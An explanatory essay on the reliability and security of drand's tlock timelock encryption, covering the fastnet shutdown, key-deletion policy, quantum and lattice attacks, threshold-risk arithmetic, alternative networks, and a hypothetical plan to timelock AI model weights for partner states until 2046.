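Some of Filecoin's nodes fell out of sync in September 2024. According to Filecoin's *Node out of sync / partial network outage* (2024), this happened because an updated code library in Lotus, a program that many of them run, made BLS signature checks fail. A partner could have the same problem in 2046 if a new version of a library rejected a genuine round signature. This is another reason to keep an old copy of the software.

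More than five years without a halt is a good record for a volunteer network, but a file locked from 2026 to 2046 needs the network to run for nearly four times as long. The League has also closed networks on purpose. In July 2020 it shut down its original network and started a new one with nine nodes and a threshold of five. According to drand (2020), the work began a week after the announcement. That closure left no timelocked files behind because the League didn't yet have unchained rounds, but the next closure could have.

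### The closure of fastnet

The League launched fastnet, its first main network for timelock encryption, on 1 March 2023. Within a few months it learned of a mistake in fastnet that led to quicknet. RFC 9380 requires a program to mix in a label when it turns a round number into a point on the curve, and each of the curve's two groups of points needs a different label. The developers had swapped the groups for fastnet, but the program still used the old group's label.

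The signatures were no less secure, but software that followed the standard rejected them. drand's own TypeScript program and two Rust programs by outside developers accepted them, so nobody noticed the mistake until someone tried to check the signatures with a C++ program. Within weeks, a second team building its own timelock scheme on fastnet found the same mistake.

The League considered four options:

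- Keep fastnet and document the mistake. This would have made drand harder for future users to adopt.
- Start a corrected network and keep fastnet running as well. This would have increased the load on the nodes by 90% and left the developers with more to maintain.
- Start a corrected network and close fastnet immediately, which would have stranded its users.
- Start a corrected network and close fastnet after several months.

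The members voted for the last option. They would cut fastnet's committee from 21 nodes to 14 and its threshold from 11 to 8, stop the network in December 2023 and delete their shares. Anyone with a file locked to a later round would never open it.

Running both networks would have kept every file on schedule. The League decided against it because of the extra work, although Romailler called the locked files the biggest problem with closing fastnet. The decision was reasonable for a network that was four months old and probably had few long-dated files. Still, it shows suppliers that the operators were prepared to leave files locked forever to save themselves work, even though fastnet was secure.

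The shutdown was then delayed. In October 2023 Romailler expected to remove three more nodes in November and shut fastnet down in the first quarter of 2024. drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set* later set a deadline of 31 October for users to move to quicknet, and drand's news list gives the year as 2024. Randamu's copy of the original announcement now gives the planned stop as "as soon as possible" instead of December, but the warning about files due in December or later is unchanged.

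The delay presumably helped, because files due in early 2024 could still open if the network was running. But it also meant that for more than a year nobody outside the League could be sure which files would open.

### Who heard about it

The League announced the closure on its blog but had no list of tlock users to notify, because people can use tlock without contacting the League. It asked developers of timelock applications to tell their users to lock their files again on the new network.

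Only someone with the unlocked contents can do that. A partner who has only the locked file depends most on the timelock, but can respond to a warning only by asking the supplier, who may be bankrupt or unwilling to help by then.

Fastnet has probably closed, but no public source seems to confirm it. In April 2025, drand's tlock instructions listed quicknet as the only main network that supports timelock encryption. The same month, drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set* (2025) announced that fastnet "is being shut down" and promised the dates, but the rest of the page is filler text about an unrelated programming example. There is no public statement that the operators have switched off the last fastnet nodes or deleted their shares.

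There also seem to be no reports of a lost file, but this is only weak evidence that nobody lost one. Someone who used fastnet in 2023 to lock a file until 2030 may not have heard of the closure and would have no reason to try opening the file yet.

### What the League would do if it closed

According to drand, if the whole League shuts down, its members will delete their keys, which is also the stated policy for fastnet. A reader quoted a fuller version of this policy in a Hacker News discussion of the paper by Rivest and colleagues. In that version, drand considered either deleting the keys or releasing them to the world.

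drand describes the effect of deletion loosely, as making files unreadable if people create them after the network has stopped. In fact, what matters is the round to which a file is locked. Suppose the League closed at the start of 2035 and its members deleted their shares. A file that someone encrypted in 2026 and locked until 2046 would never open, although it was nine years old when the network stopped. A file that someone encrypted in 2036 and locked to a round from 2034 would open immediately, because the signature for that round would already be public.

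The public key would also still work after the network closed. A program with the key built in could keep locking files to future rounds without any warning that nobody would sign those rounds.

The League would have at least three ways to deal with the master key. For a closure in 2035, they compare as follows.

| The League's choice | A file locked until 2046 | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the shares | never opens | enough operators delete every copy |
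| Hand over to a new committee | opens on time | a threshold of the old nodes and a willing new group |
| Publish the master key | opens in 2035 | a threshold of the old shares |

Deletion is better for people who would rather lose a secret than have it come out early. The supplier's weights would stay private, and the partner would again depend on the supplier's goodwill.

The policy also depends on the operators following it. If they switched off their nodes and kept their backups, nobody would sign the round in 2046, but a threshold of the former operators could still open the file for a buyer at any time. That would be worse for the supplier than deletion and no better for an honest partner.

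The League could reshare the key to a new committee, and files already encrypted would still open on schedule, even if none of the old members stayed on. It would have to do this while a threshold of the old nodes was still taking part. Organisations that need the network, such as Filecoin, would be the obvious candidates to take over.

The supplier might not like the successors. For example, it might have trusted a group that included universities in several countries, but three companies could now hold all the key shares. The supplier couldn't veto the transfer and might not notice it, because the public key would stay the same.

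Publishing the master key would need no successor and no more servers. The partner would get the weights eleven years early, and so would anyone else with a copy of the file, unless the supplier had added a second layer of encryption. Every other file locked to quicknet would become readable at the same moment, whatever its owner wanted. Programs that still relied on quicknet for random values would become unsafe, since anyone could calculate those values in advance. A threshold of operators could publish the key even if the League had voted for deletion.

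One compromise, which drand's stated policy doesn't mention, is for the operators to sign all the rounds for the following year before deleting their shares. Files due in that year could then be opened up to twelve months early, and files due later would stay locked forever.

Alternatively, a retired committee could keep its shares on offline computers and sign one round a month, at midnight on the first. Unchained rounds make this possible, and it would take very little computing. However, a threshold of members would still have to look after their shares for years and turn up when needed. Files locked until midnight on the first of a month, such as 1 January 2046, would open on time, but a file locked until any other time would need a special request to the committee.

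## Quantum computers and the mathematics under tlock

Anyone who could calculate the master key from quicknet's public key could open every locked file without an operator's help, even if the network no longer existed. There is no known practical way to do this on an ordinary computer, but a large enough quantum computer could do it.

### From the public key to the master key

In the toy network, the public key is 5·G and the master key is 5. Finding 5 from G and 5·G means solving a discrete logarithm problem. Gailly and colleagues define the real public key in the same way, as s·G, where s is the master key. Whoever has s can sign any round, so calculating s once is enough to open every locked file, whatever its date.

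An attacker could instead try to decrypt a single file by finding the random number r used to compute the point U in its header. This is the same kind of problem on the same curve and about as hard, but solving it opens only that file, so the public key is the better target.

The League's defences don't help against this attacker. A higher threshold makes it harder to collect shares, but he doesn't need them. Resharing doesn't change the public key, so he can work on the same problem for as long as he likes.

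Even an ordinary computer needn't try every possible key. In the toy network, an attacker could list 0·G, 1·G, 2·G and 3·G, then keep subtracting 4·G from the public key until the result is on the list. The public key is 5·G, and 5·G − 4·G is 1·G, so the master key is 4 + 1. With 13 possible keys, the attack takes a list of four points and at most three subtractions. In general, the work grows with the square root of the number of keys. For quicknet, the number of possible keys has 77 digits, so the attack would take about 10^38 steps. A billion machines doing a trillion steps a second each would need billions of years.

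This is an upper limit on the security of quicknet's curve, BLS12-381, because the pairing gives attackers a second way to find s. Since e(P, s·G) equals e(P, G)^s, they can look for s as an exponent among the pairing values, where other methods apply. tlock is secure only while the problem is hard both on the curve and among the pairing values.

A quantum computer would look for a repeating pattern, using a method that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. Anyone can compute the function f(a, b) = a·G + b·(5·G) from the toy network's public key. Raising a by 5 and lowering b by 1 leaves the result unchanged, so f(1, 1) and f(6, 0) are both 6·G. The increase in a, 5, is the master key, and a quantum computer can detect the pattern without trying values one by one. A longer key would make this only moderately harder.

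### Why locked files are exposed from the start

An attacker can store the encrypted file and wait until he has a quantum computer. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reports that security specialists warn government agencies about thieves who do this with stolen data. With tlock, nobody has to steal the file, because the supplier gives the partner the encrypted weights on the first day.

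A website can switch to better encryption next year and protect everything it sends from then on. The supplier could also lock the weights again under a better scheme, but the partner might keep the first copy, and the new lock would not stop that copy from being opened too soon. Locking files again was the right response to fastnet's closure because the danger then was that the old copy would never open.

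The partner wouldn't need its own quantum computer either. Whoever found the master key could sell it, publish it or use it in secret. As with colluding operators, the public record would show nothing unusual.

A quantum computer that could break tlock's encryption could also open files stranded by a shutdown. According to drand, if the League deleted its shares, the files would stay locked only until quantum computers could break them. Deletion would therefore delay their opening until an unknown date, so a supplier who would rather lose a secret than have it leak can't rely on deletion to protect it forever. Fastnet has its own master key, so opening its stranded files would take a separate calculation.

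A partner hoping for such a rescue should keep the network's public key with the file, because the header contains only the chain hash, and nobody can recover the key from that. A signature from any past round would work in place of the public key, because the master key is the number that multiplies H(round) to give the signature.

### How long the curve may last

In a May 2023 post, drand judged that a quantum computer able to break its cryptography was unlikely within five to ten years, and therefore told users to expect "at least 5 years" of long-term security from tlock. A later version of the post, by Romailler in *Security Assessment of tlock*, changes this to "about five years", which is no longer a minimum.

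Five years from the original post is May 2028, and ten years is May 2033. Even May 2033 is almost three years before the supplier's original release date of 2036, and more than twelve years before the later date of 2046. Neither version gives a calculation or the size of the machine required, so the estimate is an informed guess. But it comes from the people who built tlock, who had good reason to recommend it.

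The US government's deadlines fall in the same period. According to MeriTalk, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in a June 2026 memo to move their most important systems to quantum-resistant methods. The deadline is the end of 2030 for setting up encryption keys and the end of 2031 for digital signatures, and the remaining systems should follow by 2035. These dates are not predictions of when a quantum computer will arrive.

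tlock uses a signature as a decryption key, but the earlier deadline is the more relevant one. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that encryption is more urgent than signatures because of the threat of future decryption. A forger who gets a quantum computer in 2035 can't go back and deceive someone in 2027, but he can read a file from 2027.

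Quantum computers are still far from powerful enough to break tlock. The largest have a few thousand error-prone quantum bits, according to Thoughtworks' *Anthropic's cryptography papers*. But better software can reduce the size of the machine needed, even without better hardware. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a paper of 23 November 2026 in which AI-assisted optimisation made a quantum attack on RSA-2048 more efficient. RSA is an older public-key system that relies, like the time-lock puzzle, on the difficulty of splitting a number into two primes. The saving may not carry over to elliptic curves.

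Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, calls quantum computing "far from being a reality" and sees plenty of time to replace vulnerable systems. That may be right for systems that can be replaced, but a file handed over in 2026 and locked until 2046 has to stay secure for those 20 years under its original encryption.

### What a quantum-resistant timelock needs

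drand says that no quantum-resistant scheme for threshold identity-based encryption is in widespread use. A replacement for tlock would need that combination: one permanent public key for all future rounds, and a committee that can issue the round keys without any member knowing the master key. The committee must also be able to reshare.

The new US standards don't provide this. ML-KEM lets two parties set up a shared encryption key, and ML-DSA makes digital signatures, but those signatures don't work as decryption keys. Neither do signatures built only from hash functions, which some blockchain developers prefer.

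ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In a typical lattice problem, the attacker has a set of equations such as 3x + 7y = 4 (modulo 13), each slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, the attacker could find x and y with school algebra. With small errors and hundreds of unknowns, nobody knows an efficient way to solve them.

The need to keep certain numbers small in a lattice scheme also makes sharing the work awkward. When drand's nodes combine their partial signatures, the coefficients can be any size. In a lattice scheme, the toy network's coefficient of 8 would turn an error of 1 into an error of 8, which is large when the arithmetic only goes up to 12. A designer has to find a way around this before a committee can share the work as drand's nodes do every three seconds.

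A cruder option is the long list of keys that Rivest and colleagues proposed in 1996. It works with any public-key encryption, including quantum-resistant schemes. Suppose 15 organisations each publish one public key for every month of the next twenty years. That makes 3,600 keys, or about 7 megabytes if each takes two kilobytes. The supplier would use the 15 keys for January 2046.

The supplier would have to give up resharing. Each organisation would have to keep its private keys until 2046, and if it closed without passing them on, its share of every file would be lost. The supplier would also fix the threshold on the day of locking and could not adjust it as organisations disappeared.

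### The lattice papers of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results it had obtained using unreleased versions of its Claude models. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that Anthropic had sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks earlier. The papers mainly concerned the methods meant to replace the internet's current encryption, although rumours had circulated for days beforehand that an AI company had broken that encryption.

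The most prominent paper describes a quantum attack on structured lattices. An unstructured lattice needs a large public key because the numbers in the key have no pattern. A structured lattice generates many of its numbers from a few, which makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but an attacker may be able to exploit the pattern. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use module lattices, which are structured.

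CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of 21 cryptographers formed to review such discoveries, gives the attack's running time as roughly

n^(poly(k) · log n)

Here n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components, and poly(k) is a quantity that grows with k. If poly(k) were 1, for n = 256 the formula would give 256^8, or 2^64, which is within reach of a large computing effort. The discovery is how slowly this number grows with n. Doubling n to 512 would raise it only to 512^9, or 2^81, whereas the exponent of a fully exponential attack would double.

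But CIRG estimates that the real attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, rather than 2^64, to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Previously known attacks are much faster at these sizes, but they are still impractical. The standards also reach higher security levels by adding components while keeping n at 256, so they don't grow in the way that would most favor the new attack.

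Before the details were released, Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that structured lattices could no longer count as hard for quantum computers. He had long wondered why the standards bodies didn't accept larger keys in return for less structure. In a later update, quoted in Tsai's *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), he added that the computation required also rises exponentially with a power of the number of components. The practical effect might therefore depend strongly on whether somebody can reduce that growth.

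One cryptocurrency executive dismissed the affair as a "nothingburger", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026), published by League member Cloudflare, puts the attack's running time at longer than the life of the galaxy. CIRG agrees that the standards stand for now but expects the attack to improve soon. Its caution is the better guide for a file locked for twenty years, because a browser maker can replace ML-KEM when the attack improves and the owner of a locked file can't.

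The papers don't affect the current tlock. Thoughtworks states that they don't affect elliptic-curve cryptography, and quantum computers would have broken quicknet's curve long before one could run the lattice attack. Anthropic also reported no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. CIRG mentions separate recent attacks for ordinary computers on structured lattices, which use a result from OpenAI and run in only slightly less than exponential time.

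The papers give designers of a future timelock reason to prefer unstructured lattices. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on them, and CIRG says other findings in the release strengthen their theoretical foundation. Unstructured lattices require larger keys and make calculations slower, but a supplier who locks one file for twenty years could easily accept that.

### What an inner layer can protect

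A supplier can already make the inner layer of encryption, which only the partner can remove, quantum-resistant by using ML-KEM. CIRG suggests that adopters choose the highest security level and combine methods with different mathematical foundations. ML-KEM is based on lattices, and the US standards agency NIST has picked HQC, which isn't, as a backup for it. A supplier could require both an ML-KEM key and an HQC key to open the inner layer, so that an attacker would have to break both systems. An inner layer that used only ordinary elliptic-curve encryption would be little help, because a quantum computer that removed the timelock could remove it too.

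If somebody built such a machine in 2036 and published quicknet's master key, the inner layer would still keep out a competitor with a stolen copy of the file. But the partner, who has the key to that layer, could read the weights that day, ten years early. The supplier could hold back the inner layer's key until 2046, but then the partner would depend on the supplier again.

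## Choosing a threshold and combining several networks

The League sets quicknet's threshold, and a supplier can't change it. But a supplier can split a file's key between several networks and choose how many of them are needed to open the file. The same arithmetic applies to nodes in a committee and networks in a combination. The probabilities below are assumptions to illustrate the arithmetic, not estimates of the League's real risks.

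### The trade-off inside one committee

In a committee of n nodes with a threshold of t, any t dishonest nodes can open a file early, and n − t + 1 absent nodes prevent its release. In October 2023, quicknet had 22 nodes and a threshold of 12, so 12 dishonest nodes could open a file early and 11 absent ones would prevent its release.

Assume that each node has a 10% chance of falling into dishonest hands while a file is locked, independently of the others. The chance that this happens to exactly k nodes is

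C(22, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(22 − k)

where C(22, k) is the number of ways to pick k nodes out of 22. For k = 12 this comes to 646,646 × 0.1^12 × 0.9^10, or about 2.3 in ten million. Adding the chances for 13 or more nodes gives about 2.5 in ten million for early opening.

The estimate for non-release assumes that each node has a 30% chance of being gone by the release date and that nobody replaces it. Using 0.3 and 0.7 in the same formula and adding the results for 11 or more lost nodes gives a 3.9% chance of non-release. The 30% assumption is reasonable, since the League has announced 23 members and now has 15. Replacing lost nodes through resharing would lower the chance of non-release.

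Other thresholds for the same 22 nodes give these results:

| Threshold | Early opening | Non-release |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 in 1,100 | 0.02% |
| 10 | 1 in 48,000 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 1 in 4 million | 3.9% |
| 14 | 1 in 680 million | 19% |
| 16 | 1 in 240 billion | 51% |

A threshold of 10 looks like a better tradeoff than 12, though drand doesn't allow a threshold of half the nodes or less. Going above 12 looks like a poor tradeoff, because early opening is already very unlikely at 12 and the chance of non-release soon rises to about 50%.

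However, the figures for early opening are much less reliable than they look. If each node's chance of being dishonest is 20% instead of 10%, early opening at a threshold of 12 becomes about 1,400 times as likely, at about 1 in 2,900. Committee size also matters. If the League's 15 current organisations ran one node each with a threshold of eight, then under the original assumptions the chance of early opening would be about 1 in 30,000 and the chance of non-release about 5%.

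The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that nodes are compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance of a single event that compromises every node at once, such as an attack through a flaw in the software they all run, the chance of early opening rises to 1.00002%, about 40,000 times the original figure. Raising the threshold to 22 would not bring it below 1%, because that event would still compromise every node.

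An event that affects only some of the nodes can also do a lot of damage. Gailly and colleagues wrote in 2023 that the League kept no more than 30% of its nodes on any one cloud provider, although drand's operator guide has no such rule. On a committee of 22, that limit allows six nodes per provider. An intruder who took over those six through the provider would need only six more from the other 16. If each of the 16 has a 10% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least six are is about 1 in 300.

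### Splitting the key between networks

tlock locks only the short key to a file, so the supplier needs to split only that key. Suppose the key is 7 and the supplier again uses the line 7 + 3x, which gives the shares 10, 13 and 16. It locks the 10 with quicknet, the 13 with a second network and the 16 with a third, all until 1 January 2046. Any two of the shares give back the 7. The networks don't need to cooperate or use the same kind of encryption.

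With two networks, the supplier can split the key into two shares that are both needed, or lock the whole key separately with each network so that either network is enough.

Assume each network has a 10% chance of early opening and a 30% chance of non-release, independently of the others. The 10% is far above the result for a single committee because it has to cover events that compromise a whole network.

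| What opens the file | Early opening | Non-release |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 10% | 30% |
| Both of two networks | 1% | 51% |
| Either of two networks | 19% | 9% |
| Any two of three networks | 2.8% | 21.6% |

If the file needs both of two networks, it opens early only if both networks open early, which has a chance of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. But it opens on time only if both survive, which has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If either network is enough, the file stays safe only if neither network opens early, which has a chance of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. It fails to open only if both networks disappear.

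With two of three, the calculations are:

- early opening: 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028
- non-release: 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

With up to three networks, only a two-of-three threshold makes the file both less likely to open early and less likely to stay locked forever than a single network would. With two networks, depending on the threshold, either one leaked master key can open the file early or one shutdown can lock it forever. With two of three, any one network can leak its master key or shut down, and the file still opens on the right day. Three of five would reduce the two risks further, to 0.9% and 16%, if a supplier could find five networks.

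The third network doesn't have to be as reliable as the other two, because it affects the outcome only when exactly one of them has failed. If the first two are equally reliable, using all three carries a lower risk of non-release than using one of those two alone, as long as the third's chance of disappearing is below 50%. Above 50%, the partner would be better off with one good network. The same limit applies to the third network's chance of opening the file early.

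A group of custodians can also take the place of a network. *Timed-Release Secret Sharing Scheme with Information Theoretic Security* (2014) describes a scheme in which any k of n custodians can combine their shares to recover a secret, but only after a time server broadcasts its signal for the chosen date. Before then, even k or more custodians together learn nothing about the secret. As in the arrangement that needs both of two networks, the secret is lost if either the time server or too many custodians disappear.

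Splitting the key doesn't prevent the supplier from locking a wrong share, by mistake or on purpose. The partner might notice only in 2046, when one network has gone and the two remaining shares give the wrong key. Mysten Labs' *Seal* (2026), a design for splitting keys among several servers, has a partial remedy. Once a reader has enough shares to recover the key, the software recalculates all the locked shares and rejects the file if any of them is wrong. A sender therefore can't prepare a file whose contents depend on which servers respond. But the check can run only after the release date, when it may be too late to ask the supplier for a better copy.

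### What the networks have in common

The table assumes that the networks fail independently. If a single cause accounted for each network's entire 10% chance of early opening, requiring two of three networks would be no safer than relying on one. If it accounted for half of that chance, the chance of early opening with two of three would be about 5.8%, twice the figure in the table.

Shared operators are one such cause. drand lets one node take part in several networks. Three drand networks with the same operators would have separate master keys, but a bribed operator could misuse its key shares in all three, and an operator that shut down would be missing from all three.

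Shared software is also a risk. A flaw like the one in drand's resharing commands could expose every network that runs the same version, even if no operator belongs to more than one of them. If the networks use the same elliptic curve, an advance in attacking that curve, or a large enough quantum computer, breaks all of them.

### Candidates for the second and third networks

To encrypt a file until a future date, a sender needs a public key today whose private key will become public on that date. Most randomness beacons don't provide this. The beacon run by the US standards agency NIST, for example, gets its values from hardware that measures a quantum-mechanical effect, according to Raikwar and Gligoroski. Those values have no connection to any public key, so a sender can't encrypt a file to one that doesn't exist yet.

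Some other timelock services themselves depend on drand. Aragon ZK Research's *How to Build a Time Lock Crypto Service* describes a way to produce ordinary public keys whose private keys anyone can calculate after a set time. The calculation relies on drand, so a supplier who combined this service with quicknet would still depend on a single committee.

*Thetacrypt* (Barbaraci, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) names drand, the Internet Computer and Partisia Blockchain as widely used platforms that include threshold cryptography. It notes that such platforms build the cryptography for their own applications, which makes it hard to reuse elsewhere.

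The Internet Computer, a blockchain platform that runs programs called canisters, is the most promising of the alternatives. Internet Computer's *VetKeys* explains how a canister can request a key that the platform's nodes can derive only if a threshold of them cooperate, and lists timelock encryption among the uses. The feature is live on the main network.

On quicknet, the nodes themselves do not produce the key until the right time. On the Internet Computer, a canister's code determines when the key is requested, so the supplier would have to make sure that nobody could change that code. Each request also requires a fee. A key belongs to one canister, so if that canister had disappeared by 2046, no other could obtain the key.

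Seal, which Mysten Labs designed for the Sui blockchain, already splits a file's key among several servers. The sender chooses the servers and the threshold, for example three of five, and can give a server more weight by assigning it several shares. One of the sample policies is a timelock, under which each server checks the blockchain's clock before it gives out its key. The servers identify a policy by its first published version, even after an upgrade, so it appears that anyone with the right to upgrade the policy could remove the time check. To prevent this, the supplier would have to give up that right.

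The servers can be single machines or committees. According to Sui's *Key Server Operations for Decentralized Server Type*, any group can set up a committee without permission and later replace members while keeping the public key. The new committee must include enough old members to meet the old threshold, whereas a drand committee can hand over to an entirely new group. A supplier that wanted to use Seal until 2046 would need operators willing to stay that long or to arrange their own gradual replacement.

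Shutter, a network that hides blockchain transactions and votes until a set moment, is a weaker candidate. It has a registry where users can set the time when its servers, called keypers, should release a key. But in August 2025, only six of its 11 keypers were online, one more than the threshold of five, and three of those six were internal. In *Keyper Compensation Program*, 0xAlex proposed paying keypers 50 USDC a month (roughly $50) if they stayed online 90% of the time and answered messages, and project members voted in favour.

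In January 2026 the threshold was five of nine, with seven keypers active, according to Shutter Network. By April it was six of eleven, and brainbot (2026), the company that coordinates the keypers, counted only six as active. On that count, losing one of them would have stopped the service. The company also reported problems during recent committee changes.

It is hard to check whether Shutter's operators are independent of the League's. brainbot's *Keyper Compensation (February & March 2026)* (2026) lists many of them under nicknames such as "jayjay" and "moodman". In February, four operators each qualified for payment for two keypers, although an operator's two keypers may belong to Shutter's two separate committees.

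For now, a supplier that wanted two of three would probably do best with quicknet, the Internet Computer and a Seal committee, which would spread the risk across different operators and software. But all three use the same curve, BLS12-381, and Mysten Labs lists quantum resistance as future work. The Internet Computer and Seal also need their blockchains to keep running until 2046. Seal's design paper dates from January 2026, so there is little evidence that it is more likely than not to last twenty years.

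The supplier and the partner could instead set up their own committee. The Thetacrypt software library makes this easier by providing six threshold schemes and a simple communication layer that lets it run without a blockchain. They would still need to find a dozen organisations willing to run it until 2046, which would be much harder than installing it.

### A puzzle as a fallback

A supplier could also put a second copy of the key in a time-lock puzzle, so that the partner could calculate the key if quicknet shut down. This would work even if every operator had deleted its shares. But the partner would need only one copy of the key, so solving the puzzle before the chosen date would open the file early.

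That date would depend on the solver's hardware. The specially configured chips that solved Rivest's 1999 puzzle were about twenty times as fast as Fabrot's ordinary processor. If the supplier in 2026 sets a puzzle that would take the fastest chips twenty years to solve, a partner with a computer a twentieth as fast would need 400 years.

Progress in chips makes the date uncertain even for the fastest solver. If the best speed doubled after ten years, half the work would remain in 2036 and would take five more years, so the file would open in 2041. The supplier could allow for this by making the puzzle harder, but if chips didn't improve as expected, the partner would wait until long after 2046.

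The partner also has to start before anyone knows whether quicknet will survive. If quicknet closed in 2035 and the partner started only then, a twenty-year puzzle would open in 2055. Running the puzzle from the first day uses twenty years of electricity, and the result is useless if quicknet works. A quantum computer could also skip the work by finding the two secret primes.

The puzzle causes less trouble as one of three shares, with two networks holding the others. Solving it early is then not enough to open the file, and if one network is lost, the file can still be opened as long as somebody solves the puzzle in time. If somebody solves it well before 2046, either network is enough to open the file, with a 19% chance of early opening and a 9% chance of non-release. If nobody ever solves it, the file needs both networks, and the chances are 1% and 51%. The supplier can't know in advance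 which case will apply.

### Renewing short locks

A custodian could lock the key for three months instead of twenty years, recover it when the lock opens, and lock it again. At each renewal, the custodian could choose the best network and encryption available. The League gave several months' notice before closing fastnet, so a three-month lock would have opened in time for the custodian to switch. The custodian could also move to a quantum-resistant scheme once one exists.

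Renewing the lock doesn't cancel the previous one. Anyone who copied the locked key in January can open that copy in April, even though the custodian has since locked the key again until July. So the partner could hold the encrypted weights, but the custodian would have to keep the locked key from everyone, including the partner, until 2046.

Who has to trust whom then depends on who holds the key. If the partner held it, the partner could read the weights after the first three months instead of renewing the lock. If the supplier held it, the supplier could refuse to hand it over in 2046, leaving the partner little better off than with an ordinary contract. An independent custodian could release the key early or withhold it, and a court or government could order it to do either.

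Each renewal also gives someone a chance to copy the key while it is unlocked. Twenty years of three-month locks require 79 renewals. If each has a 0.1% chance of a leak, the total risk is about 7.6%. One-year locks require 19 renewals, which lowers the risk to about 1.9%, but the custodian then has to wait up to a year to leave a failing network.

Several custodians could each hold one share of the key and renew that share's lock separately, so that no single refusal or leak would matter. Two 2018 Ethereum projects, Kill Cord and Kimono, used a simpler form of this idea. According to *ETHTID* (2021), they split a key among Ethereum nodes and rewarded the nodes for publishing their shares only at a certain time. Custodians who renewed their locks for twenty years would do much the same job as a drand committee, but for a single customer who would have to find and pay them.

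## Keeping AI model weights locked for decades

Suppose an American AI company signs an agreement with six partner states in December 2026. Their hospitals, ports and tax offices will use its model over the internet, and each state also gets an encrypted copy of the weights. The company locks the file's key to quicknet round 235,191,412, so the states should be able to decrypt the file from midnight UTC on 1 January 2046. This agreement is hypothetical, as nobody seems to have published a plan to use tlock for AI weights.

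### The agreement in 2026, 2030 and 2046

The supplier can change the model, the network or the date until it hands over the file. After that, it can't postpone the release. The partner states can't read the weights yet, but they can copy the file and rehearse opening it. For example, they could lock a small test file to a round ten minutes away and check that their staff and computers can open it on time.

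Suppose that in March 2030 the US government orders the company to end its service to two of the six states. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, many countries that develop AI are already hedging in case Washington restricts access or uses their dependence as leverage. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes growing attempts by Washington to show that it can reclaim control of the most advanced AI, including through economic coercion at home.

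The locked file doesn't help the two states, because their hospitals need a working model within hours and the file won't open for almost sixteen years. The League's operators couldn't help either without cheating. The two states can negotiate, go to court or switch to another model, all of which they could have done without a timelock.

The timelock doesn't discourage the cut-off either, because the file opens in 2046 whether the supplier provides twenty years of perfect service or leaves after three. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses a related problem with deposits between states. In its example, the United States hands assets to a third party and loses them if it uses powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. If the deposit came back on a fixed date, the United States could wait for that date and then break its promise. To influence what a supplier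 does in 2030, an agreement needs a consequence that depends on the supplier's conduct that year.

A series of shorter locks would be more useful. If the supplier handed over every new model with a two-year lock, a state that lost its service in March 2030 could immediately run any model it had received before March 2028. Newer models would open over the following two years. The supplier would have to accept that others could run its two-year-old models, which may not be a great sacrifice at the current pace of AI development.

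If quicknet is still running on 1 January 2046, the League publishes the signature and all six states, including the two that lost their service, can open their files and get the same weights. The supplier can't stop them, even if it has a new owner or its government has since banned the export of weights. If quicknet has closed, all six have to ask the supplier for the weights, and it may refuse.

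### Checking what is in the file

In 2026 each partner state receives a large file of random-looking data. It could contain the promised weights, an older model or noise.

The file's size is not a serious obstacle to checking it. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese report on an analysis by the research company RedMonk. At two bytes per parameter, the file would be 4.8 terabytes, which a computer processing a gigabyte a second could encrypt or hash in 80 minutes.

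The most practical check is an inspection before encryption. The partner states send inspectors to a secure room with a computer that both sides have examined and that has no connection to the outside. It would then work as follows:

1. The inspectors put their own questions to the model and compare its answers with those of the online service.
2. The computer hashes the weights, encrypts them and locks the file key with tlock.
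3. Before erasing the file key, the computer decrypts the new file and confirms that the result has the same hash.
4. It locks the file key a second time, with the same random string σ. The same inputs always produce the same locked key, so any difference would reveal that the file contains the wrong one.
5. The inspectors leave with the encrypted file and the hash, and both sides watch the destruction of the computer's memory and disks.

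The partner states must trust that the supplier hasn't tampered with the computer in the room, and the supplier must trust that the inspectors can't smuggle anything out. The file key is only 16 bytes, short enough for a person to memorise, so the computer must never display it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar data centre, trusted by both sides, for checking how a country trained a model. Inspectors would rerun a small part of the training and confirm that it produced the expected weights. To prevent leaks, the paper suggests restricting how much information can leave the building and using on-site staff with limited outside contact. It rates the idea as moderately feasible and one to six years away. The partner states have an easier task, because they don't need to know how the supplier trained the model.

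Without an inspection, the supplier could publish a hash of the weights in 2026, and the partner states could use it in 2046 to check that they had received the data the supplier had committed to. But the hash alone would not show that the data were a working model, because random noise can also be hashed.

Verifiable encryption could in theory replace the secure room. The supplier would publish a zero-knowledge proof that the file decrypts to data with the published hash, and another that a model with this hash gives certain answers. But proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. If proving took 100,000 times as long, one machine would need about 15 years to prove the 80-minute hash, or a thousand machines could share the work and finish in under a week. The proofs would also have to cover decrypting the file and running the model. A rich supplier might manage this one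 day, but an inspection is much cheaper.

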